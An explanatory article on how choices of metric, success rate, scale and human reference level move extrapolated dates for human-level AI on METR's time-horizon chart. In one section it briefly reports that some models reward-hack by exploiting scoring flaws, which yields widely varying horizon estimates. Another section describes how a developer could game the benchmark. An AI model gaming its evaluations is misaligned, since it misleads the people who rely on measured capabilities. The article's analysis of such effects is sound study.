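# How the choice of metric and scale changes extrapolated dates for human-level AI

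## How an extrapolated crossover date is calculated

Trend extrapolation is one way to forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human abilities. A forecaster chooses a measure of AI performance, plots its value for systems from several years against their release dates, and fits a line through the points. The forecaster also chooses the value that counts as human-level, called the human reference level. The crossover date is the date at which the fitted line reaches that level. This date is usually in the future, so the forecaster has to extend the line past the last measurement, and the forecast holds only if progress continues to follow the line.

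Many of the dates in circulation since 2025 rely on a single chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the chart and gave a crossover date. If the trend is naively extended, it reaches software tasks that take a person one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The AI Futures Project, which produced the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin quotes and disputes this assessment in *Against the METR graph*. He thinks the tasks are too artificial, and the human testers too few and too unrepresentative, for the chart to be good evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

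The dates matter because people act on them, or are at least alarmed by them. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, as expecting an "intelligence explosion" (AI systems rapidly speeding up their own improvement) in 2027. It also quoted Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, as saying that some evidence naively implies extreme superintelligence within a year. Most people in the AI safety community still think the extreme risks are a few years away. The new evidence that influenced them most was a METR report on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR concluded that, judging by scores on well-specified tests, AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, though Anthropic redacted the most important data. Such measurements also affect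 company policy. Kwa and colleagues note that many leading developers have committed to choosing their safeguards according to measured capabilities.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's chart plots each AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need, so the horizon measures difficulty rather than how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon would therefore usually finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours, when it succeeds.

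To measure the length of the tasks in its original suite of 170, METR first hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes about three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a trading-strategy testing program run thirty times faster takes eight hours. Kwa and colleagues gathered over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and used the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) of the successful times as the length of each task. For 21 tasks without timed attempts, they used researchers' estimates.

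Then each model attempts every task, about eight times. Success gets rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, to the decline. The probability p that a model completes a task of human length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where the fit finds h and β separately for each model. At t = h the ratio is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success drops as tasks lengthen. The 80% horizon comes off the same curve: p = 0.8 requires (t/h)^β = 1/4, which gives t = h × 4^(−1/β). In the 2025 data it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

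The 50% chance here is an average over very uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest.

The curve also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Extending an AI system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

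### From time horizons to a date

In the second stage, METR regresses the logarithm of each model's horizon on its release date. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, because equal distances on that scale represent equal ratios. Kwa and colleagues fitted the line by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The line covers models from GPT-2, released in 2019 with a horizon of 2 seconds, to o3, released in 2025 with a horizon of 110 minutes. The estimated doubling time is 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

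Such a line has the equation log(horizon) = a + b·t. Here t is the date, b is the slope, and a is the intercept, the height of the line on the day from which t counts. Putting the human reference level H in place of the horizon and solving for t gives the crossover date t*:

t* = (log H − a) / b

With logarithms to base 2, b is the number of doublings per day and 1/b is the doubling time in days.

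A crossover date can be calculated by hand from two models in METR's January 2026 table. OpenAI's GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, has a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. In this example, H is 167 hours (10,020 minutes), the working month that Kwa and colleagues used.

- Between the two releases lie 986 days and log2(320/3.5) ≈ 6.51 doublings, so the doubling time is about 151.4 days.
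- Counting t from the release of GPT-4, a = log2(3.5) ≈ 1.81 and b = 1/151.4.
- Since log2(10,020) ≈ 13.29, t* = (13.29 − 1.81) × 151.4 ≈ 1,738 days after 14 March 2023, which is the middle of December 2027.

A line through two points fits them exactly, so it does not show how much the data scatter around the trend. METR's regression over every model in the table since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days, and regressions over other periods give different values. On a linear scale, where equal distances represent equal differences, a straight line through the same two points would not reach 167 hours until 2108.

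Fithian found that for tasks under 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. About 3.1 of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 fall in that range, while all five doublings still to come lie above it.

A forecaster can also fix the date and solve for the horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast she made this way in January 2026. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours and assumed slightly less than two doublings a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent growth might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, compared with about 7.5 on the two-point line. But METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Lee (2026), in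 *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could yet tell a real acceleration from a statistical artifact.

### How far an error moves the date

Forecasters who disagree about H can calculate how much the disagreement changes t* without refitting the trend. Multiplying H by k raises log2(H) by log2(k), which moves t* later by log2(k)/b. Since 1/b is the doubling time, this is a delay of log2(k) doubling times. An error that inflates every measured horizon by a factor of k makes the intercept a too high by log2(k), so the true date is later than the calculated one by the same number of doubling times. A change that multiplies every value by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged is called a level shift.

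Kwa and colleagues rely on this when they argue that, even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, AI agents would be doing a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks in less than a decade. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 1.9 years at 207 days each. The two-point example has a shorter doubling time, so a tenfold overestimate would move its crossover date from December 2027 to May 2029.

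*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data, treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the spread between testers would raise or lower all horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or six months in the example. Taking failed human attempts into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%, which would make the date eight to twelve weeks earlier. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It could still be wrong if METR's stronger testers took the harder tasks, but the data needed to test this are not public.

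An error in the doubling time changes the growth rate, so the log2(k) rule does not cover it. Its effect increases with the number of doublings left. Claude Opus 4.5 is five doublings short of 167 hours, so a doubling time 10% longer from there on would delay the date by about 75 days. If H were ten times higher, 8.3 doublings would be left and the delay would be about 125 days.

Much of the argument over METR's chart is about whether its errors are in the level or the slope. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how AI performs in their own research work. He finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that AI can do by more than a hundredfold. He concedes that under exponential growth a hundredfold gap is only about 7 doublings, which at 151 days each take less than three years.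 His case therefore depends on the slope. He argues that on OpenAI's internal tasks, the horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that continues, the gap will widen, and adding a fixed delay to the forecast won't correct it. June to October is a short period, though, and METR's report on Anthropic is evidence that the slope has become steeper.

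METR has changed its measurements since January. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted parameters away from extreme values. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less (METR, 2026), which made the trend line flatter as well as lower. If Claude Opus 4.5 lost the full 20% and GPT-4 lost nothing, the doubling time would lengthen to 159 days and the crossover date would move three months later, to the middle of March 2028. If every model had lost 20%, the date would have moved seven weeks later.

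The other difficulty was a shortage of long tasks. The longest in the 2025 suite took people 30 hours, far short of 167, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update in November 2026. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review.

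### The choices behind the date

Even with perfect data, somebody has to make five choices before the formula returns a date. In the two-point example they were these:

- The metric is the 50% time horizon on software tasks. An 80% horizon, or a different benchmark, has a trend of its own.
- The human reference level is one working month. A forecaster could as easily have picked a week or a year.
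- The scale is logarithmic and the curve is a straight line on it, which amounts to assuming that the horizon goes on doubling every 151 days.
- The fitting window, meaning the span of dates and the set of systems behind the line, consists of two models that came out 32 months apart.
- The error interval is missing. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 alone runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and "December 2027" shows none of that.

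## Choosing what to measure

The line through GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's 50% time horizon for software tasks reaches a working month in December 2027. The date would change if the forecaster required 80% success, scored the answers differently, or tested the models on mathematics or a research team's everyday work. Switching between two metrics that grow at the same rate is a level shift, which moves the date by a fixed amount wherever the human reference level is set. Switching to a metric that grows more slowly causes a delay that depends on how far away that level is.

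Suppose metric B gives horizons one-eighth as long as metric A's, a gap of three doublings. If both horizons double every five months, B reaches any human reference level 15 months after A. If B's horizon doubles only every ten months while A's still doubles every five, B reaches a level two doublings above A's current horizon 40 months after A does, and a level five doublings above it 55 months after.

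### How reliable the system has to be

METR's logistic curve gives a horizon for any success rate p. Solving its formula for the task length t gives

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

At p = 0.8, (1 − p)/p is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The ratio of the two horizons depends only on β. The 80% horizon is a quarter of h when β = 1 and about a sixth when β = 0.77, which matches the range that Kwa and colleagues found in the 2025 data. Those gaps are 2 and 2.6 doublings, so at the example's doubling time of 151 days, requiring 80% success instead of 50% moves the crossover date from December 2027 to between October 2028 and January 2029.

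This is a level shift only if β stays about the same across models. METR reports very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons, and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about rapid AI progress, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99% success. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. In the formula, the fraction is 1/99 at p = 0.99, so for the same two values of β the 99% horizon is between 99 and about 380 times shorter than h. The 99% horizon would then reach one working month between September 2030 and July 2031, about three years after the 50% horizon does. But this calculation relies on the far end of the curve, where METR has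 little data.

The right success rate for a forecast depends on how serious a failure would be. If a person or a program can easily spot a bad answer, 50% might be enough, because the AI agent can try again. But GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, so retrying could raise its success rate near its horizon to about two thirds at most.

### Two meanings of 80% success

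Even after choosing 80%, a forecaster has to decide what the percentage refers to, because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss examined the consequences by refitting METR's data with an item response model, a standard tool in educational testing. The model gives each AI system an ability score and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. In Moss's version, average difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time people take, and each task deviates from that average by a random amount.

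Typical success is the chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length. Marginal success is the chance of completing a task picked at random from all tasks of that length. The two agree at 50% but not at 80%. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task of average difficulty, and that half of all one-hour tasks are easier than this and half are harder, each by 3 units of log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The model then succeeds on about 99% of the easy tasks and 17% of the hard ones, or 58% overall. This is below 80% because an easier task can raise the success rate by at most 20 percentage points, while a harder one can lower it by up to 80. Overall success reaches 80% only on much shorter tasks.

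Under exponential growth, with a doubling time of 4.3 months, Moss's model reaches one-month tasks at these dates:

| Definition of success | Mean date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| 80%, typical | February 2029 | July 2028 to October 2029 |
| 80%, marginal | October 2030 | December 2029 to October 2031 |

The two 80% intervals don't overlap, so the choice of definition matters more here than the statistical uncertainty in Moss's model. Moss describes the gap between the two 80% horizons as roughly tenfold, but at this doubling time a tenfold gap would delay the date by only 14 months. The dates are 20 months apart, which implies a factor of about 25. Moss's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, fit the larger factor, with a typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. Moss also writes that the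 gap changes timelines by no more than about a year. That is roughly true of the faster-than-exponential curves in the reanalysis, where the delay is 11 to 14 months, but not of the exponential curve.

Moss assumed that METR's published 80% horizons were typical horizons, and concluded that they overstate what AI can do by about a factor of ten. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that they are closer to marginal horizons, because METR fits its curve to all attempts at all tasks of a given length, including hard ones. METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes for the newest model on Moss's chart, which Kwa thought was Claude Opus 4.5. Moss's figures for that model were 110 minutes (typical) and 5 minutes (marginal). Kwa expected better modeling to raise METR's figure, because errors in the human task times make the fitted curve too flat and the 80% horizon too short.

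Alex Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, agreed with Moss that the marginal definition is the right one and had used it in a separate Bayesian model. But Barry's 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's. Barry guessed that Moss had overestimated how much difficulty varies, because Moss included tasks whose human time METR had estimated rather than timed, and a bad estimate looks like an unusually hard or easy task. Barry recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a timed attempt, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the timed average. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had timed attempts.

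Moss conceded that it had been wrong to call METR's horizons typical, but doubted that they were marginal either. He added that estimates of the 80% horizon still depend heavily on prior assumptions. If Barry's factor of two carries over to the newer data that Moss used, Barry's and Moss's marginal horizons differ about 17-fold, even though they agree on the definition. That is about four doublings, or a year and a half at Moss's doubling time. Barry's explanation seems more convincing, because Moss's model cannot distinguish a hard task from a badly estimated one, and if Barry is right, the October 2030 date is too late.

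### What counts as a success

A horizon also depends on which attempts METR accepts. Some models exploit flaws in the scoring program instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag such attempts. Several human reviewers then decide whether to change the scores of the flagged attempts.

In June 2026, METR estimated three 50% horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted cheating: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. The lowest and highest are about 4.6 doublings apart. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that puts the doubling time in METR's November 2026 update at about 3.6 months. At that rate, 4.6 doublings take 16 to 17 months. GPT-5.6 Sol was 14 months short of a 167-hour working month by the lowest estimate, four months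 short by the middle one, and already past it by the highest. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this task suite, and only the 11.3-hour estimate is below that limit.

If every model cheated equally often, a stricter scoring rule would lower the whole trend line without changing its slope, but if newer models cheat more, the slope changes too. If GPT-4's horizon is 3.5 minutes under every rule, then in the 39 months from its release to June 2026 the horizon doubled 7.6 times using the lowest value for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10.2 times using the middle one and at least 12.2 times using the highest. The corresponding doubling times are 5.1 months, 3.8 months, and 3.2 months or less.

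### Subject area

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR measured horizons in other fields, it found similar exponential trends at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. This implies a level shift, but the shift could be very large. A thousandfold difference in horizon is ten doublings, which would take three years at 3.6 months per doubling.

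The mix of subjects also matters within METR's suite. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models' horizons lay during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours, yet METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. It had failed all the tasks between two and four hours, of which there were probably six, mostly cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic had been careful about training its models in cybersecurity because those skills also help attackers. A developer that started training on these contests could raise its model's horizon without improving it at other work of the same length, and this would look like faster general progress on METR's chart.

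The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI, covers a wider range of subjects. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Separate scores by subject show that a model can be stronger in one subject than another. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering.

The index is not a percentage, so six points is a larger gap than it may sound. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, which makes six points 1.2 doublings, or a factor of 2.3. Six points can also be converted directly into time. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives two estimates of how fast the best score is rising. Epoch AI's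 estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, and the other is 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. At these rates, a six-point rise takes 4.4 to 5.1 months. If the human reference level were the same score in both subjects, AI would reach it about that much later in software engineering than in mathematics.

The delay stays fixed only if both subjects improve at the same pace. Suppose instead that mathematics gained 16.4 points a year and software engineering 14. Mathematics would reach a score of 190 after about 15 months and software engineering after about 22, so the gap would grow to nearly eight months. Both rates are for the whole index, and the subjects' real rates might differ by more or less than this.

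### Benchmark tasks and real research work

Unlike most paid work, METR's tasks are designed to be self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can check. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when scoring is holistic rather than automatic.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents, working without human intervention, finish real tasks that its own researchers give them. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the success rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

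Success varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run and 72% of technical questions. They succeeded on only 35% of training launches, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports, and 29% of jobs building environments for training and evaluation. Their lowest rate was 25%, on code for inference systems, which run finished models for users. With β = 1, METR's formula makes the horizon proportional to the odds of success, p/(1 − p). If the tasks were equally long, the horizon for monitoring would be about 11 times the horizon for inference code, a difference of over a year within one company at 3.6 months per doubling. Monitoring tasks may well be shorter, which would make the real difference smaller.

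Naam used the companies' own data to estimate the 80% horizon for real research tasks at 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than OpenAI's own because he corrected for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. He then used the relation between ECI scores and METR's horizons to estimate what the benchmark would predict. The predicted horizon for OpenAI is nearly nine hours, 33 times his estimate from the company's data, and the one for Google is 41 times his estimate.

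If the two horizons stay a factor of 33 apart, the lower one lags by five doublings, or 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Starting from October 2026, the benchmark-based 80% horizon would reach a working month in January 2028, and the one for OpenAI's real tasks would reach it in July 2029. Part of this gap arises because, as Naam notes, an expert who knows the field may work up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. A tenfold difference in speed would account for 12 of the 18 months.

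### Whether the gap is growing

Naam's argument that OpenAI's internal horizon also grows more slowly than METR's is about 80% success, from June to October 2026. The success rates for March and October allow a rough check with METR's formula. In that formula the odds of success are (h/t)^β, so doubling the task length divides the odds by 2^β. The geometric middles of the two length ranges are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, exactly one doubling apart. In March the odds fell by a factor of 2.0 from the shorter range to the longer one, which means β = 1. In October they fell by a factor of only 1.58, which means β = 0.66. Solving for the horizons gives:

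| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

If this estimate is right, Naam's claim holds for 80% success but not for 50%. The agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail, but hardly more reliable on short ones. At 50% success, they improved slightly more slowly on real work than on METR's benchmark, but at the same pace as the line through GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

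The 80% result is much less certain than the 50% one because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. The published percentages are rounded, and within the rounding error the 80% horizon could have doubled in six months or not grown at all, while the doubling time of the 50% horizon stays between roughly four and six months. Naam had a longer time series from OpenAI, but it covers only one company.

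The same pattern may appear in METR's own results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon was around 15 minutes, so its β was about 1. Claude Opus 4.5's horizons were 320 and 42 minutes, which give a β of 0.68. If β is falling, the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon, and moving from one to the other is no longer a level shift. But these are only two models, measured on different versions of the task suite. METR's view that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar is based on many more models.

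The extrapolated date depends heavily on which growth rate continues. The 80% horizon at OpenAI has to double 9.3 times to go from 16 minutes to a working month. It would get there in July 2029 if it doubles every 3.6 months, around the end of August 2030 if it doubles every five months, and in 2041 if it doubles every 19 months.

The slower rate may be misleading if the agents were doing a different kind of work in October than in March. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. Suppose agents did only two kinds of task, monitoring training runs, with 79% success, and writing inference code, with 25% success. If monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to two fifths, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

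The success rates overstate the agents' improvement if researchers learned to delegate the jobs that agents do well, which would strengthen Naam's case, and understate it if researchers began delegating harder jobs. The mix of jobs probably changed, because Infobae reports that agents worked about 11 times as many hours per researcher in October as in May. OpenAI could distinguish between the two explanations by recomputing every month's success rate with the proportion of each task type held fixed. TechRadar's figures for broad categories (69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure) combine August to October, so they can't show whether agents improved within each category since March.

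METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, is a different kind of test because it includes tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Judgment starts from a lower level and might also improve more slowly, plausibly because it is harder to train. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. This supports Naam's argument that benchmark trends don't carry over to all research work.

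But METR's results don't show that the slope is lower, because they are from only one point in time. Forecasters also can't extrapolate from a score of zero on a log scale, because no number of doublings raises it to a human reference level. OpenAI's interviews with its researchers contain a little evidence of improvement. For GPT-6 Astra, the pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. The researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. Forecasters can't extrapolate a date for judgment tasks until METR repeats its tests on later models and at least some of those models produce an evaluation that METR's staff find useful.

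## Setting the human reference level

METR's chart shows the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, but it doesn't mark which length counts as human-level, so forecasters have to choose one. (Forecasters who extrapolate computing cost have the same problem with estimates of the brain's computing power.) The task lengths in use range from tens of hours to infinity, and the choice between them can move the date by years.

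In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss calculates that under exponential growth the 50% horizon reaches one month in September 2028 and 125 years in July 2032. The higher level is 1,500 times the lower one, or 10.6 doublings, which take almost four years at Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months. The 95% interval for one month ends in May 2029, about two years before the interval for 125 years starts in June 2031. The choice of level therefore changes the date by more than the statistical uncertainty in either estimate.

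### From a working week to no limit

Some reference levels are based on what an AI system might do once it reaches them. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* reports METR's view that a horizon of tens of hours might be enough to automate AI research substantially, and that a horizon of one month might be enough to do catastrophic harm to society. The working month that Kwa and colleagues used is therefore better understood as a warning level than as a measurement of what people can do.

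The AI Futures Project needs a reference level for its "automated coder", an AI system that could take over all the programming at an AI company. Moss uses a time horizon of 125 years. Nobody can time a person on a task that long, so the figure can only be a judgment about how far benchmark performance must go before it carries over to real work. Naam credits the *AI 2027* forecasters with recognizing that AI might do much worse on real work than on METR's benchmark. If the gap is 33-fold, as Naam estimates for OpenAI, a one-month horizon on real tasks corresponds to a benchmark horizon of nearly three years. A 125-year benchmark horizon would correspond to one month of real work only if the gap were 1,500-fold.

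A forecaster could also set the reference level at an infinite time horizon. In a note on the limitations of its method, METR acknowledges a good argument that artificial general intelligence would have one. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so this level gives a date only if the curve grows faster than exponentially.

The table applies these levels to the line through GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which has a doubling time of 151 days. It also includes levels of one year and three years, which the AI Futures Project has used for the automated coder.

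| Level | Working hours | What it stands for | Crossover date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 40 | Substantial automation of AI research ("tens of hours") | February 2027 |
| One month | 167 | Catastrophic harm to society | December 2027 |
| One year | 2,000 | Automated coder, newer AI Futures requirement | June 2029 |
| Three years | 6,000 | Automated coder, older AI Futures requirement | February 2030 |
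| 125 years | 250,000 | Automated coder, the level Moss uses | April 2032 |
| No limit | Infinite | Artificial general intelligence | Never |

The practical meaning of the longer horizons is unclear. METR asks whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. METR's tasks can't settle this because they are self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a human, while most jobs that take people months require collaboration. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* objects more broadly that horizon length doesn't seem to describe differences between people. For example, the unusual productivity of Isaac Newton or James Watt doesn't seem to have come from a longer time horizon in any meaningful sense.

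Even "one month" is ambiguous. A month has about 167 working hours but 730 clock hours, a difference of 2.1 doublings, or nine months at Moss's doubling time. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes with a doubling time of 4.3 months gives 167 hours in September 2027, a year before Moss's date. Moss may have counted clock hours, which would explain nine of those twelve months.

### A lower requirement or faster progress

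The AI Futures Project cut its requirement for an automated coder from three years to one. Dividing the requirement by three removes log2(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings, so the date would have moved earlier even if no AI system had improved. When a forecaster changes the requirement and updates the data at the same time, readers need to know how much each change moved the date.

In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. Claude Opus 4.5's measured horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The example dates below extrapolate from Claude Opus 4.5 at each of these doubling times. They are not the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which come from a more complicated model.

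| | Three years required | One year required |
|---|---|---|
| Before METR's revision | July 2030 | November 2029 |
| After METR's revision | July 2029 | December 2028 |

Together the two changes bring the date forward by 19 months. The lower requirement accounts for about nine of those months if the forecaster applies it first and about seven if the new data come first, because the doubling time is shorter in the new data. The new data account for the other 10 to 12 months. Only that part is evidence about AI, and it isn't purely evidence of faster progress. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so a slightly different trend.

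### Where the human times come from

A level of 167 hours also depends on METR knowing how long its tasks take people. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four timed attempts per task in the 228-task suite. For 29% of tasks, METR had no usable measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

The gaps are largest for long tasks, which matter most for current models. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the other 26. Before the revision, it had measured 6 of 14. Newsroom America describes the human times for the very long tasks added in November 2026 as estimates.

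Errors in the task-length estimates matter more when the long tasks share them, because otherwise much of the error averages out. METR argues that even a shared error would hardly affect the long-run doubling time, because its task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. That is 13.3 doublings, so a twofold error in the lengths of the longest tasks would change the number of doublings by only 7.5%.

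But the same error matters much more over a short period, as Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out. If METR misjudged the length of the long tasks, it might also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes nine months later, which implies a doubling time of 3.7 months. If the long tasks really take people half as long as METR thinks, Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon would be 160 minutes. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon were unchanged, the doubling time would be 6.4 months, close to the seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025, and there would be little acceleration.

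METR averages its measured times with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an arithmetic mean does. An arithmetic mean would make the average times about 25% longer. If horizons lengthened by the same proportion, the two-point example's date would move seven weeks earlier. METR leaves out failed attempts because testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But someone who gives up after six hours has still shown that the task can take longer than that, so leaving these attempts out tends to make tasks look shorter.

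### Hired testers and experts who know the code

How long a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that AI time horizons can differ greatly depending on which people serve as the reference. METR timed skilled professionals on isolated tasks that require no previous knowledge of a codebase. On real software, a newcomer must learn how the program works before changing it, while the person who maintains it may know immediately where the problem is. METR notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its testers. At the tenfold ratio that Naam cites for experts in the field, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes of tester time would be 32 minutes of expert time.

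METR's times are therefore too long for forecasting when AI will match the engineers who build AI systems, but they may be too short for comparing AI with the average hired tester. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, and that the others would presumably have needed longer. Witkin considers the testers unrepresentative and describes them as METR's peers.

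The human reference level also depends on which tools people can use. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's method to a benchmark of machine-learning problems, uses a median AI researcher without AI assistance as its human reference. METR let its testers use language models on one group of research tasks, which should have made them faster and the resulting AI horizons shorter. The WeirdML human times are also a language model's estimates rather than measurements, so a 10-hour horizon on one benchmark is not equivalent to a 10-hour horizon on the other.

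A forecaster can correct for a faster or slower reference person by multiplying every task time by one factor, if that factor is the same for short and long tasks. It may not be, because knowing the code probably speeds up a day-long task much more than a three-second one.

### How errors in the human times affect the trend

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis treats the human times as uncertain to allow for failed attempts, averages based on only a few people, and rough estimates for tasks that no tester completed. Errors in these times turned out to affect the horizons much more than they affected the doubling time.

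The confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. If this applies on a logarithmic scale, Claude Opus 4.5's interval of 170 to 729 minutes would grow to roughly 154 to 807 minutes. ErnestScribbler also considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3, which is much larger but changes every horizon by the same factor, so the doubling time stays the same.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger testers took the harder tasks. If they did, the hard tasks would look shorter than they are for an average tester, because strong testers finish quickly. Hard tasks are mostly long ones, so the error would grow with task length and change the slope.

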